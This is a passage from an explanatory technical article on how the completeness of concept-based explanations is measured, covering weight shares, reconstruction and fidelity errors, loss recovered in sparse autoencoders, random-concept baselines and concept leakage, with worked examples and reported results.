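The standard model's insertion area on the birds is 0.742, oddly higher than its 70% accuracy with all concepts. The area is the average height of the curve, so accuracy must have been higher with some concepts missing than with all of them. This is probably because the ranking depends on the correct class. For a photograph of a cardinal, the test first restores the concepts that matter most for cardinals, so the order itself carries information about the answer.

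*CBM-Bench* also tests five models that discover their own concepts. The accuracy of most of them collapses when a few top concepts are removed, and *CBM-Bench* concludes that these models are largely output-complete. A steep deletion curve shows that a predictor depends on its top concepts, but only the insertion curve tests whether those concepts would be enough on their own.

Output completeness differs from η mainly in keeping the predictor fixed as concepts are removed. Suppose a set contains "striped" and an exact copy of it, and the predictor weights them equally. Removing the copy leaves η unchanged, because a newly trained decoder can get the same information from the original concept. The fixed predictor, however, loses half its evidence for stripes, so its accuracy may fall. Output completeness therefore measures how a particular predictor uses its concepts, while η measures what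 information they contain. Unlike η, the areas are also not compared with an original network or corrected for chance.

The choice of zero as the replacement value also matters. If zero means "absent", setting "has wings" to zero gives the predictor evidence against a bird as well as hiding the concept. *CBM-Bench* acknowledges that its results depend on this choice.

### Choosing the number of concepts

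Accuracy is sometimes higher with fewer concepts. On the medical abstracts, a linear predictor with 25,893 features scored 73.6%, while a predictor using the 100 concepts that Stammer and colleagues selected scored 76.0%. With limited training data, the larger predictor may have fitted accidental patterns in the extra features.

Beyond that point, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up. One rule is to stop adding concepts when accuracy comes within a fixed distance of the original network's. Stammer and colleagues tried three such tolerances. On Imagenette, the loosest cut the number of concepts from 34 to 25 and changed the accuracy gap from +0.3 points to −0.3. On the set of machines, it cut the number from 143 to 89 and changed the gap from +0.3 to −0.6. It changed nothing for the dog breeds, because another stopping rule had already ended the search. On the skin lesions, validation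 accuracy predicted test accuracy poorly, so a precise tolerance there would give false confidence.

Stammer and colleagues describe another stopping rule, from an earlier method for text, which keeps adding concepts until the contribution of its residual branch levels off. Levelling off can mean that the set is complete, or only that the pool has no more useful concepts. Training a predictor on the whole pool helps distinguish the two. If it does no better than one trained on the selected set but falls well short of the original network, the pool probably lacks concepts the task needs, and searching it for longer won't help.

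The right number of concepts also depends on how many a person has to read. For someone trying to understand a single prediction, the number of concepts active for that input matters more than the total number in the set. One of the self-discovering models in *CBM-Bench* averages 615 active concepts per photograph, which is too many to read. With nested dropout, a predictor can instead add concepts until its confidence is high enough. In examples from Stammer and colleagues, it passed 90% confidence after two concepts for a gorilla and three for a boxer dog, but took 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear.

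A person checking the whole model has to look at every concept, so fewer concepts make the check easier. The check is necessary because automatically generated names can be wrong. On Imagenette, an automated system named one concept after a petrol-pump nozzle and a car's fuel inlet, but the concept also responded to handles that more plausibly belonged to chainsaws. A person can find such a mistake by looking through 34 concepts, but would probably miss it among the 8,192 in the original pool.

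## Measuring completeness from weights, reconstructions and outputs

The completeness score and the accuracy curves depend on correct labels. Labels can be expensive, and accuracy can stay the same while the network's outputs change substantially. Researchers can also measure completeness without labels, using the weights of the head, activations rebuilt from the concepts, or the network's outputs.

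To illustrate the differences, suppose the head computes the zebra score from two activations, a₁ and a₂, as 3a₁ + 4a₂ − 1. The concept set contains a single concept vector, which points along the first axis, so its concept score is a₁.

### The share of a class's weights

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, measure completeness from the weights of the network's last layer. They split the network at a point after which all operations are linear, so each class score is the inner product of the activations at that point and a weight vector w, plus a constant. In the example, w = (3, 4).

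In their method a concept is a subspace with several directions, so a concept such as "tyre" can vary in several ways and still count as one. They cluster activations so that each cluster lies close to a subspace, then use principal component analysis to find the directions that span it. Finally, they split w into a part that lies in the span of all the concepts and a part, w⊥, that is perpendicular to it. The score is

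η_w = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

The subscript distinguishes η_w from the accuracy-based η. If the first axis is the only concept, w⊥ is (0, 4), so η_w = 1 − 16/25 = 0.36.

This calculation is exact and takes almost no time once the concepts are known. It requires no trained decoder or new examples. But it ignores how the activations vary across examples. Suppose a₂ is 1 for every photograph. The term 4a₂ is then always 4, so a decoder can add it as a constant and recover every zebra score exactly from the concept. Accuracy doesn't fall, but η_w is still 0.36.

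η_w can also overstate completeness. If the only concept is the second axis, η_w is 0.64. But if a₁ ranges from 0 to 10 and a₂ only from 1 to 1.1, then a₁, which the concept leaves out, can change the zebra score by 30, while the concept can change it by only 0.4.

η_w is also computed for one class at a time, whereas a prediction depends on the differences between class scores. Suppose the weights for "horse" are (−3, 4). The second activation then adds the same amount to both classes' scores and can't affect which one is predicted. The first axis is enough to choose between them, although η_w is 0.36 for each.

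These problems make it hard to compare networks. For photographs of estate cars, five concepts reached an η_w of 0.89 in one ResNet-50 and 0.49 in another trained with a newer procedure. Across ten classes, the newer network scored lower with 30 concepts than the older one did with three. Vielhaben and colleagues take this as evidence that the newer network's activations have a richer structure. The lower scores could also arise because its weights are larger in directions along which the activations barely vary. Measuring how well the concepts recover the class scores would help distinguish these explanations.

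### Contributions and the unnamed residual

The same method divides each individual class score among the concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues split the activations into one part per concept and a residual that is perpendicular to all of them. The inner product of each part with w is its contribution:

class score = sum of concept contributions + residual contribution + constant

If a photograph has activations (2, 1), the concept contributes 3 × 2 = 6 and the residual contributes 4 × 1 = 4. With the constant of −1, the total is 9, exactly the zebra score. Doing this separately at each position in the picture produces a heatmap of where each concept raised or lowered the score.

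The sum is exact for any set of concepts because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. Kůr and colleagues make a similar point more generally, treating the method's full decomposition, including the residual, as a case of perfect reconstruction. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the named concepts explain much. How much they explain depends on the size of the residual, but even a residual contribution near zero may consist of two large effects that cancel.

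Someone who looked only at the named concepts in one of Vielhaben and colleagues' examples would miss all the evidence against the prediction. They explained a police van prediction with enough concepts to reach an η_w of 0.5. From sample images, they tentatively identified the concepts as windows and livery, livery, blue lights, buildings and tyres. The first two dominated the class score. The unnamed residual, which mostly covered the background, was the only part that lowered it.

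Using subspaces greatly reduces the number of concepts. Over ten classes, the newer ResNet-50 needed an average of 4.8 subspace concepts to reach an η_w of 0.5, compared with 146.7 principal components. However, each subspace had 44.2 directions on average, so the 4.8 concepts used roughly 210 directions in total, and each concept's name has to cover much more. At the extreme, a single concept that spans all the activations would score 1 and explain nothing. Vielhaben and colleagues recognise this problem, and they judged the concepts from a k-means version of their method, which averaged 74.7 directions each, to be very broad and hard to tell apart.

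### Rebuilding the activations

ICE, short for invertible concept-based explanation, measures what is lost when someone converts activations to concept scores and back. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, designed it partly to fix a weakness of ACE. ACE discards some image segments and reduces the others to membership of a cluster, which makes it difficult to get back from the explanation to a prediction. ICE instead writes the activations as

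activations = concept scores × concept vectors + U

where U is the residual. The product of the scores and vectors gives rebuilt activations, and the unchanged head can take these as input.

The reconstruction error is the distance between the original and rebuilt activations, and the fidelity error is the distance between the head's outputs for them. The two can differ greatly because the head's output changes more along some directions than others. In the zebra example, an error of (0.3, 0.4) in the activations changes the class score by 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5. An error of (0.4, −0.3) has the same length but changes the score by 3 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.

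Zhang and colleagues use two measures of fidelity. The first is the share of images whose predicted class is the same with the original and rebuilt activations. The second is the total absolute difference between the class scores, divided by the total magnitude of the original scores. If two images have scores of 10 and 5, and the rebuilt activations give 8 and 6, this relative error is (2 + 1) / 15 = 0.2. Unlike the first measure, it reflects changes too small to alter a prediction.

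The researchers compared three ways of finding concepts, using between 5 and 50 concepts per class. Principal component analysis had the best fidelity. Non-negative matrix factorisation was close behind, though the gap widened as the number of concepts grew. Clustering was the worst because it replaces the activations at each position with the centre of one cluster. With at least 30 concepts, classifying from the rebuilt activations reduced accuracy by 2 to 5% for the first two methods. This estimate may be favourable, because the researchers fitted separate concepts for each class and considered only five candidate classes for each prediction.

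Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the concepts. Each of 157 participants saw images with a highlighted region and chose which of five concepts the region matched, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Network and images | Non-negative matrix factorisation | Clustering | Principal component analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
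| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

The method with the best fidelity produced the concepts that people found hardest to recognise. Concepts from non-negative matrix factorisation were clearly easier to recognise than those in all three comparisons, but were easier than concepts from clustering by a statistically significant margin only on Inception-V3. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend non-negative matrix factorisation as a compromise between fidelity and interpretability.

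### Loss recovered in language models

Researchers usually get a language model's concepts from sparse autoencoders and call them features. Reconstruction error can be especially misleading for these models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied unusually large activations that appear in a few positions and can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. If an autoencoder reconstructs that direction perfectly but misses a third of the variance in all the others, it misses only a third of the remaining 0.1%, so it appears to explain about 99.97% of the total variance.

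This is close to what Delisle and Tan found in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. Their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. When they removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error in the other directions fell by 33.9% in this model, but by only 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models they tested.

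The alternative is to measure how much worse the language model predicts text when it has to work with rebuilt activations. Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, so the text itself supplies the correct answers. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which runs the model three times on the same text:

- once unchanged;
- once with the activations at the chosen layer set to zero;
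- once with those activations replaced by the autoencoder's reconstructions.

Each run gives an average cross-entropy loss, and the loss recovered is

(loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

For example, a model might have an original loss of 3.0. If zeroing the activations raises the loss to 11.0 and using the reconstructions gives 3.4, the loss recovered is (11.0 − 3.4) / (11.0 − 3.0) = 0.95. The formula has the same form as the completeness score, but uses zeroed activations as the baseline instead of random guessing.

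But zeroing a layer damages a language model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. A model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency might have a loss of 7.0. With that as the baseline, the same autoencoder would score (7.0 − 3.4) / (7.0 − 3.0) = 0.90, and its share of unrecovered loss would double from 5% to 10%.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report that their largest autoencoder, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2% of the loss in GPT-4. Yet with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4's loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. Gao and colleagues consider the equivalent training compute a more natural measure. Delisle and Tan instead report the rise in loss directly, which needs no baseline but makes different models harder to compare.

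### What loss recovered fails to predict

High loss recovered doesn't guarantee useful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could assign a separate one to every possible set of activations. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, but the features would reveal nothing about how the activations are organised.

The problem also arises with ordinary autoencoders. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 of them, using seven designs, and compared them on eight measures. At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and specific features together, recovered less of the loss than some other designs. But they did best on several other tests, including how well a single feature detects a labelled concept.

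They also did best on absorption, a fault in which, for example, a feature for words starting with S is active for 95% of such words but not the rest, because other features have taken over those cases. As the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, loss recovered generally rose, but absorption got worse for every design, if only slightly for Matryoshka. Choosing an autoencoder by its loss recovered could therefore mean choosing one with less reliable features. Karvonen and colleagues regard a good balance of reconstruction and sparsity as necessary but not sufficient.

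Some of the tests in SAEBench are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) recommends abandoning two tests that measure the effect of deleting features, both of which Matryoshka autoencoders did well on. On synthetic data with known features, a perfect autoencoder scored lower on one of these tests than 11 of 35 trained ones. This weakens the case for the Matryoshka design, but part of the case against relying on loss recovered still stands, because the test of detecting labelled concepts agreed reasonably well with the known features and Chanin did not examine the absorption test.

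Chanin also found that reconstruction error distinguished between autoencoders more steadily than any other measure. But low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) also used synthetic data with known features. Three of the four designs they tested found only 7 to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

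Two autoencoders can also recover similar amounts of loss with largely different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Loss recovered was already close to its final level at 5 million. But in one language model, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens, and 29% of those learned from 50 million, closely matched a feature learned from 500 million. The features someone examines may therefore depend on the training run, even if loss recovered has almost stopped changing.

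### The least error any predictor can reach

Like the completeness score, fidelity error depends on the decoder as well as on the concepts. Kůr and colleagues remove this dependence by defining completeness error as the lowest error that any predictor q could reach from the concept scores:

completeness error = inf_q RMSE(f(x), q(v(x)))

RMSE, the root mean squared error, is the square root of the average squared distance between two outputs. The symbol inf_q means the lowest value that any choice of q can reach or approach. The best q gives the average output of all inputs with the same concept scores, so completeness error measures how much the network's output varies among those inputs.

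The target is the network's output f(x), not the correct label, so a complete concept set has to reproduce the network's mistakes as well.

Completeness error is linked to the other two errors by a chain of inequalities:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The first inequality follows from the definition. Running the decoder g and then the head h is one way to predict the output from the concept scores, so the best possible predictor must do at least as well.

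The second needs a limit on how much the head can magnify a difference in activations. A head has a Lipschitz constant L if, for any two sets of activations a and a′,

|h(a) − h(a′)| ≤ L × |a − a′|

Let a be the original activations, Φ(x), and a′ the rebuilt ones, g(v(x)). The left side is then the error in the output for one input, and the right side is L times the error in its activations. Squaring both sides, averaging over all inputs and taking the square root gives the second inequality.

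For the zebra head, L is the length of the weight vector (3, 4), which is 5. Suppose the decoder keeps a₁ and always fills in 1 for a₂. The table compares the case where a₂ is always 1 with the case where it is 0.5 for half the photographs and 1.5 for the other half.

| Second activation | η_w | Completeness error | Fidelity error | L × reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
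| 0.5 or 1.5, depending on a₁ | 0.36 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 or 1.5, unrelated to a₁ | 0.36 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

In the second row, a better predictor could work out a₂ from a₁, so the concept contains all the necessary information and the decoder causes the error. In the third row, no predictor can do this, so the information is missing. Fidelity error is the same in both rows, and η_w is the same in all three.

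The chain guarantees a small completeness error when the reconstruction error is small and L isn't very large. But the reconstruction error can be large without anything important being missing, since the head's output may not depend on what the decoder got wrong.

### How close the bounds are in practice

Kůr and colleagues checked the inequalities in the ResNet-50 test described earlier. Each of three runs used 25,000 images, half for fitting the concepts and half for measuring the errors. They cut the network at two late layers where the head is linear, so they could calculate L exactly.

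The second inequality always held, as it must, but the bound was loose. Fidelity error was 25 to 27% of its upper bound just before the final layer, and only 9 to 11% at the earlier cut, after the network's last block of convolution layers.

The gap has two causes. L describes the direction to which the head is most sensitive, while the actual errors were spread over many directions. This accounts for a factor of about 0.26 at both layers. At the earlier cut, the head also averages over 49 positions in the picture, so errors at different positions partly cancel. This contributes another factor of about 0.38, making the combined factor at that cut about 0.10.

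The bound was loose, but the ratio hardly changed with the method or the number of concepts. At either layer, a method with half the reconstruction error would have had roughly half the fidelity error. Reconstruction error was therefore a good guide for comparing concept sets in this network, but it may not be in language models with one dominant direction.

The first inequality is harder to check because nobody can try every possible predictor. Kůr and colleagues fitted new heads, which reduced the error by at most about 9% and did not reduce it for k-means just before the final layer. These results only put an upper limit on the completeness error.

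The bounds are less useful for layers further from the output. When the head has several layers, the simplest way to get a valid L is to multiply the layers' constants. If each of ten layers could at most double a difference, L would be 1,024, and even a tiny reconstruction error would guarantee little about the output. Completeness error is also in the units of the class scores, so an error of 2 may be serious in one network and trivial in another.

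### When contributions add up

Contributions are easiest to calculate when the decoder and the head are both linear. Kůr and colleagues compare three common rules for measuring what a concept contributes to an output:

- **Insertion:** start with all concept scores at zero, restore one concept, and measure the change in output.
- **Occlusion:** start with all the scores in place, set one concept to zero, and measure the drop in output.
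- **Gradient times input:** multiply each concept score by the output's rate of change with respect to that score.

If the output is a weighted sum of the concept scores plus a constant, all three rules give the same contributions. Their sum with the constant exactly equals the output from the rebuilt activations. It may still differ from the network's original output, and the size of the difference is the fidelity error.

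The rules can disagree when concepts interact. Suppose the output is the product of two concept scores, 2 and 3, giving 6. With insertion, each concept contributes 0, because the other is still at zero. With occlusion, each contributes 6, because removing either one reduces the output to 0. Gradient times input also gives 6 for each. The contributions therefore add up to 0 with insertion and 12 with the other two rules, although the output is 6.

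In the ResNet-50 test, contributions from the four methods with linear decoders added up almost perfectly. With a nonlinear decoder and 50 concepts, the sums were off by 2.4 to 3.5 points for insertion, 4.2 to 4.5 for occlusion, and about 0.1 for gradient times input. For comparison, the fidelity error of the linear methods on the same class scores was about 6. Kůr and colleagues derived an upper bound on the error for nonlinear decoders, but it was hundreds of times larger than the actual error.

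Adding concepts doesn't necessarily solve this problem. As the number of concepts grew, the nonlinear decoder's fidelity error fell, but the total error of the insertion contributions stayed nearly the same. A concept set can therefore recover the outputs better without giving more accurate contributions.

### Comparing the measures

Each measure keeps different parts of the calculation fixed, so the same concept set can do well on one and badly on another.

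| Measure | What it holds fixed | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight score, η_w | Concepts and final linear layer | A class's weight vector and the span of the concepts | How much the activations vary, and which weights the classes share |
| Reconstruction error | Concepts and decoder | Original and rebuilt activations | Which differences affect the output |
| Fidelity error | Concepts, decoder and head | Outputs from original and rebuilt activations | Information in the concept scores that the decoder fails to use |
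| Loss recovered | Autoencoder and language model | Prediction loss with original, rebuilt and zeroed activations | Changes in individual predictions that cancel out on average, and whether the features are meaningful or reproducible |
| Completeness error | Concepts and original network | The network's outputs and the best possible predictions from the concept scores | Whether the concepts are understandable, and whether the head uses them |

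## How random concepts and leaking scores inflate completeness

A set of meaningless concepts can get a perfect result on almost any of these measures. If a layer describes each input with d numbers, the scores for any d independent directions determine those numbers exactly, even if the directions mean nothing.

Take d = 2 and a photograph with activations (3, 4). Suppose someone picks two directions at random and gets (1, 2) and (3, −1). The photograph's scores are

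- 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11;
- 3 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 5.

A decoder can undo this by computing (11 + 2 × 5) / 7 = 3 and (3 × 11 − 5) / 7 = 4. The same two formulas work for every photograph, so the head always receives the original activations. The true completeness score η is therefore at least 1, and the reconstruction, fidelity and completeness errors are all 0. The decoding fails only if both directions lie on the same line, which almost never happens when they are chosen at random.

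For VGG-16, d is only 512, because the same concept vectors apply at every position. With plain inner products, 512 random vectors would form a complete set. A threshold makes this much harder. The cosine between a random direction and a patch's activations is typically about 1/√512, or 0.04, so a threshold of β = 0.2 would set nearly all the scores to zero. With β = 0, which Yeh and colleagues used for their animal photographs, about half would stay nonzero.

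### Why a few random directions can be enough

A single random score isn't enough to recover a photograph's two activations. For example, photographs with activations (3, 4) and (5, 3) both score 11 in the direction (1, 2). But a classifier only has to separate the classes. If all zebras are near (3, 4) and all horses are near (−3, −1), which scores −5, one random direction is enough to separate them.

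*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) states that if a linear predictor can separate the classes using the activations, then with high probability one can also separate them using random concept scores, once the number of concepts is on the order of d.

Their experiments suggest that far fewer can be enough. They used a version of CLIP that describes each image with 512 numbers. Each concept was a phrase of one to five words picked at random from an English word list. They trained a linear predictor to sort CIFAR-10 images into their ten classes using only the scores for these phrases. A linear predictor given all 512 numbers reached 94.6% accuracy, and the last column shows how much of its above-chance accuracy the phrases recovered.

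| Random phrases | Accuracy | Share of above-chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.5% | 0.63 |
| 16 | 72.0% | 0.73 |
| 32 | 84.0% | 0.87 |
| 64 | 89.8% | 0.94 |
| 128 | 91.3% | 0.96 |
| 512 | 92.6% | 0.98 |

In principle, 512 independent phrases should lose no information. The small remaining gap may arise because the vectors for English phrases point in similar directions, which makes some information hard to extract in training.

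Wang and Paschke also compared random phrases with the same number of concepts from LaBo, a method that asks a language model for relevant concepts and selects a useful subset. In the table below, the second-to-last column is LaBo's share of above-chance accuracy. The last column uses the same formula but replaces chance accuracy with the accuracy from random phrases.

| Dataset | Concepts | Random phrases | LaBo | All activations | LaBo, relative to chance | LaBo, relative to random phrases |
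|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Human actions | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Bird species | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% | 0.93 | 0.17 |

LaBo's concepts look about equally good on all five datasets when compared with chance, but using random phrases as the baseline shows that they are clearly most useful for birds. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, they beat random phrases by only about 1.5 times the standard deviation between random-phrase runs.

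Even the advantage on birds doesn't come entirely from meaning, because LaBo selects its concepts and the random phrases weren't selected. Results from Wang and Paschke's own model, which uses a decision tree, give a rough idea of how much selection matters. The model identified 47.1% of the birds with random phrases, 57.5% with concepts picked at random from a pool of relevant ones, and 65.8% with the most predictive concepts from that pool. Relevance therefore added about 10 points and selection about 8.

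The tree is meant to limit how well random concepts score, and with 64 random phrases it reached only 76.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary predictor. But the tree divided the phrases among four branching points, so each decision used about 16. With 64 phrases at every branching point, it reached 88.9%. The lower score seems to come from using fewer directions at a time, so a smaller concept set would have a similar effect.

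### Information in the decimals

Random concepts can inflate completeness because there are many of them. A single meaningful concept can also inflate it if its score is graded. Suppose a detector for "striped" gives zebras about 0.97 and tigers about 0.91. A person reading the explanation would learn only that both animals are striped, but a decoder can learn that a score above 0.94 means "zebra". This is leakage because the decoder is using a difference in scores that isn't part of what "striped" means.

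Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues demonstrated this in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) with a concept designed to be uninformative. Their data points form four clusters in a plane, and the concept is whether a cluster is in the upper half. Each half has one cluster with label 0 and one with label 1, so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the label.

The last column shows what the concept scores at the cluster centres would be if they depended only on height, through the standard logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−height)).

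| Cluster centre | Upper half? | Label | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | No | 0 | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | No | 1 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | Yes | 0 | 0.73 |
| (−1, 2) | Yes | 1 | 0.88 |

All four scores are different, so a flexible decoder can work out the label. Lockhart and colleagues trained a small network to detect the concept, then predicted each point's label from the three training points with the most similar scores. Accuracy was 0.856 with graded scores and 0.495 when they rounded the scores to yes or no. If the original network were always right, the graded scores would give this useless concept an η of about 0.71.

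A simpler decoder would reduce the leakage but not remove it. In the table, a decoder with a single cut-off could predict label 1 for every score above 0.2 and be right for three of the four clusters.

The same thing happened with images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a 3" and "is a 4". Lockhart and colleagues removed every 3 and 4 from the data, so neither concept was present. Graded scores still gave an accuracy of 0.673, compared with 0.505 for yes-or-no scores.

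### Measuring leakage

If people have labelled the concepts, researchers can compare what the scores reveal with what the labels reveal. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, do this with mutual information, I, and entropy, H, which measures uncertainty. Let vᵢ be the score for concept i, tᵢ its true yes-or-no label, and y the class. Concepts-task leakage is

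CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(vᵢ; y) − I(tᵢ; y)] / H(y))

In the cluster example, the true concept label gives no information about the class. If the graded score determined the class completely, CTL would be 1.

Interconcept leakage measures whether two scores reveal more about each other than the true labels do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(vᵢ; vⱼ) / √(H(vᵢ)H(vⱼ)) − I(tᵢ; tⱼ) / √(H(tᵢ)H(tⱼ)))

For example, the "striped" score might be slightly higher for horse-shaped animals even though "striped" and "horse-shaped" are unrelated in the labels. Averaging over concepts or pairs of concepts gives a figure for the whole model.

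Parisini and colleagues checked both measures by replacing a model's concept scores with the true labels. A head that relies on leaked information should predict less accurately after this replacement. They measured how far its accuracy fell below that of a head trained on the true labels. Across eight experimental settings, the correlation of this gap with CTL ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and with ICL from 0.41 to 0.86.

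Their experiments also show that concept accuracy can't rule out leakage. Two models that classified images of coloured shapes had perfect accuracy on both the concepts and the final task. When the researchers replaced the concept scores with true labels, one model lost no accuracy, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of the reference accuracy.

Leakage tends to be worse when the concepts aren't enough for the task. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from their datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. If the remaining concepts' meanings can't express the missing information, training rewards the model for encoding it in the concepts' scores. The completeness-based search for concepts creates a similar incentive, because it also rewards scores that predict the correct label.

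CTL examines one concept at a time, so it can miss information that only a combination of scores reveals. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead measure the whole set:

leakage = H(y | t) − H(y | v, t)

Leakage is how much the scores v reduce uncertainty about the class when all the true concept labels t are already known. It is estimated by comparing the cross-entropy losses of two classifiers, one trained on the true labels and the other on the labels and scores together. If the losses are 0.60 and 0.35, the estimated leakage is their difference, 0.25.

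Makonnen and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of leakage. The estimates mostly fell when they reduced the leakage, but the results varied with the type of classifier. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. This can happen if the extra inputs make the second classifier harder to train. Like completeness scores, leakage estimates therefore depend on how well a trained model extracts information.

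### Training on shuffled concept labels

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) uses a test that doesn't require estimates of mutual information. The test randomly reassigns the concept labels among the training images, so a photograph of a zebra might get the concept labels of a lorry. The class labels stay correct. Each concept is as common as before and occurs with the same other concepts, but the concept labels are no longer related to the image. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance after retraining on these data.

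Park tested four models with shuffled concepts on CIFAR-100, where chance accuracy is 1%. Two models with yes-or-no concepts, a bottleneck model and Park's own, both scored 1.0%. A model that represents concepts through correlated random variables scored 5.0%. A label-free concept bottleneck model scored 65.3%, slightly above the 64.8% it reached with the real concepts. This model uses graded scores and is trained to reproduce CLIP's ratings of how well each image matches each concept.

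The linear algebra of random directions probably explains this result too. The label-free model had 892 concepts. Learning them from shuffled ratings should produce 892 roughly random directions, enough to preserve everything in a typical CLIP embedding of 512 or 768 numbers. The result shows how much information the scores can carry without meaning. In normal use, however, the model discards concepts it hasn't learned well. Park had to switch off this filter because it would have removed all the shuffled concepts.

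Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If a concept is present in 30% of images and the labels are shuffled, the best prediction is 0.3 for every image, which rounds to "no". A model with yes-or-no concepts may therefore fall to chance because it gives every image the same scores, and it could still leak when trained on real labels.

### Whether yes-or-no scores can leak

Parisini and colleagues say that models with yes-or-no concepts can't leak by construction, while Makonnen and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, say that these models do leak, though less. The disagreement may stem from how the head is trained. Parisini and colleagues' definition requires a head trained on the true concept labels, so it can't have learned from the detector's mistakes.

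A completeness decoder learns from the detector's output. Suppose a stripe detector often mistakes fence rails for stripes, and the horses in a dataset usually stand behind fences. The decoder can then learn that "striped" is evidence for "horse", even if the detector gives only yes-or-no scores.

Even with rounding, a large set of random concepts can still inflate completeness. In two dimensions, the signs of 50 random scores divide the plane into 100 sectors with an average angle of 3.6 degrees. The signs therefore identify the direction of the activations almost exactly, though they give no information about the activations' length.

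### When leakage is useful

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept sets are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can anticipate every concept a task will need. For example, a model without the concept "scales" may be unable to recognise reptiles. If the model can use only the meaning of its concepts to make predictions, it will be inaccurate and few people will want to use it. It needs some way to use information that the concepts lack.

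The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first is that the part of the representation outside the concepts, r, contains everything about the class that the concepts miss:

I(y; r | t) ≈ I(y; x | t)

The second is that each concept's information stays in a separate part that a user can correct without disturbing the rest. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for wrong predictions made after replacing all the concept scores with true labels.

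The main evidence comes from the bird dataset with only 22 concepts. One model had 22 concept scores plus 500 unlabelled numbers that could encode any information. The comparison model had only the concepts, and its head learned from the true labels.

| Model | Accuracy on species | Concept detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and 500 unlabelled numbers, with the penalty | 73.3% | 0.937 |
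| Concepts only | 47.6% | 0.939 |

The leaky model was much more accurate, detected the concepts almost as well, and improved when users corrected its concepts. It also seemed to use the concepts similarly. For each species, on average 4.3 of the model's five largest weights matched those of the concept-only model, compared with 4.5 for two concept-only models from different training runs. Without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.0, and some kinds of leaky model barely responded to corrections.

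This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to ruin a model's response to corrections. The comparison of weights is less convincing, because 500 small weights can together matter more than five large ones. The gain of 26 percentage points also suggests that the unlabelled numbers matter a lot. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help models learn misleading shortcuts.

Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about incomplete concept sets. If even a flexible head can't do the task from the true concept labels, and no more labels are available, they advise treating the task as unsuitable for a concept-based model. The choice depends on whether someone needs an accurate model with a partial explanation or one whose predictions the concepts fully explain.

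The dispute matters less for measuring completeness. The extra 26 points come from information that the 22 concepts don't contain, so they shouldn't count towards the concepts' completeness, even if that information improves the model. When the concept scores are separate from the unlabelled numbers, as they are here, researchers can calculate η from the concept scores alone.

### Controls to report with a completeness score

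A completeness score is much easier to interpret next to the score of an equally large set of random concepts. The random set should go through the same steps as the real one. If researchers picked the real concepts from a large pool because they predicted the labels well, they should pick the random ones from a random pool in the same way. With a threshold, uniformly random directions are too weak a comparison, since nearly all their scores become zero. Random vectors with the same average and spread as the activations would be a stricter test. (Kumar and Ahuja also use random concepts, but to check the measures themselves.)

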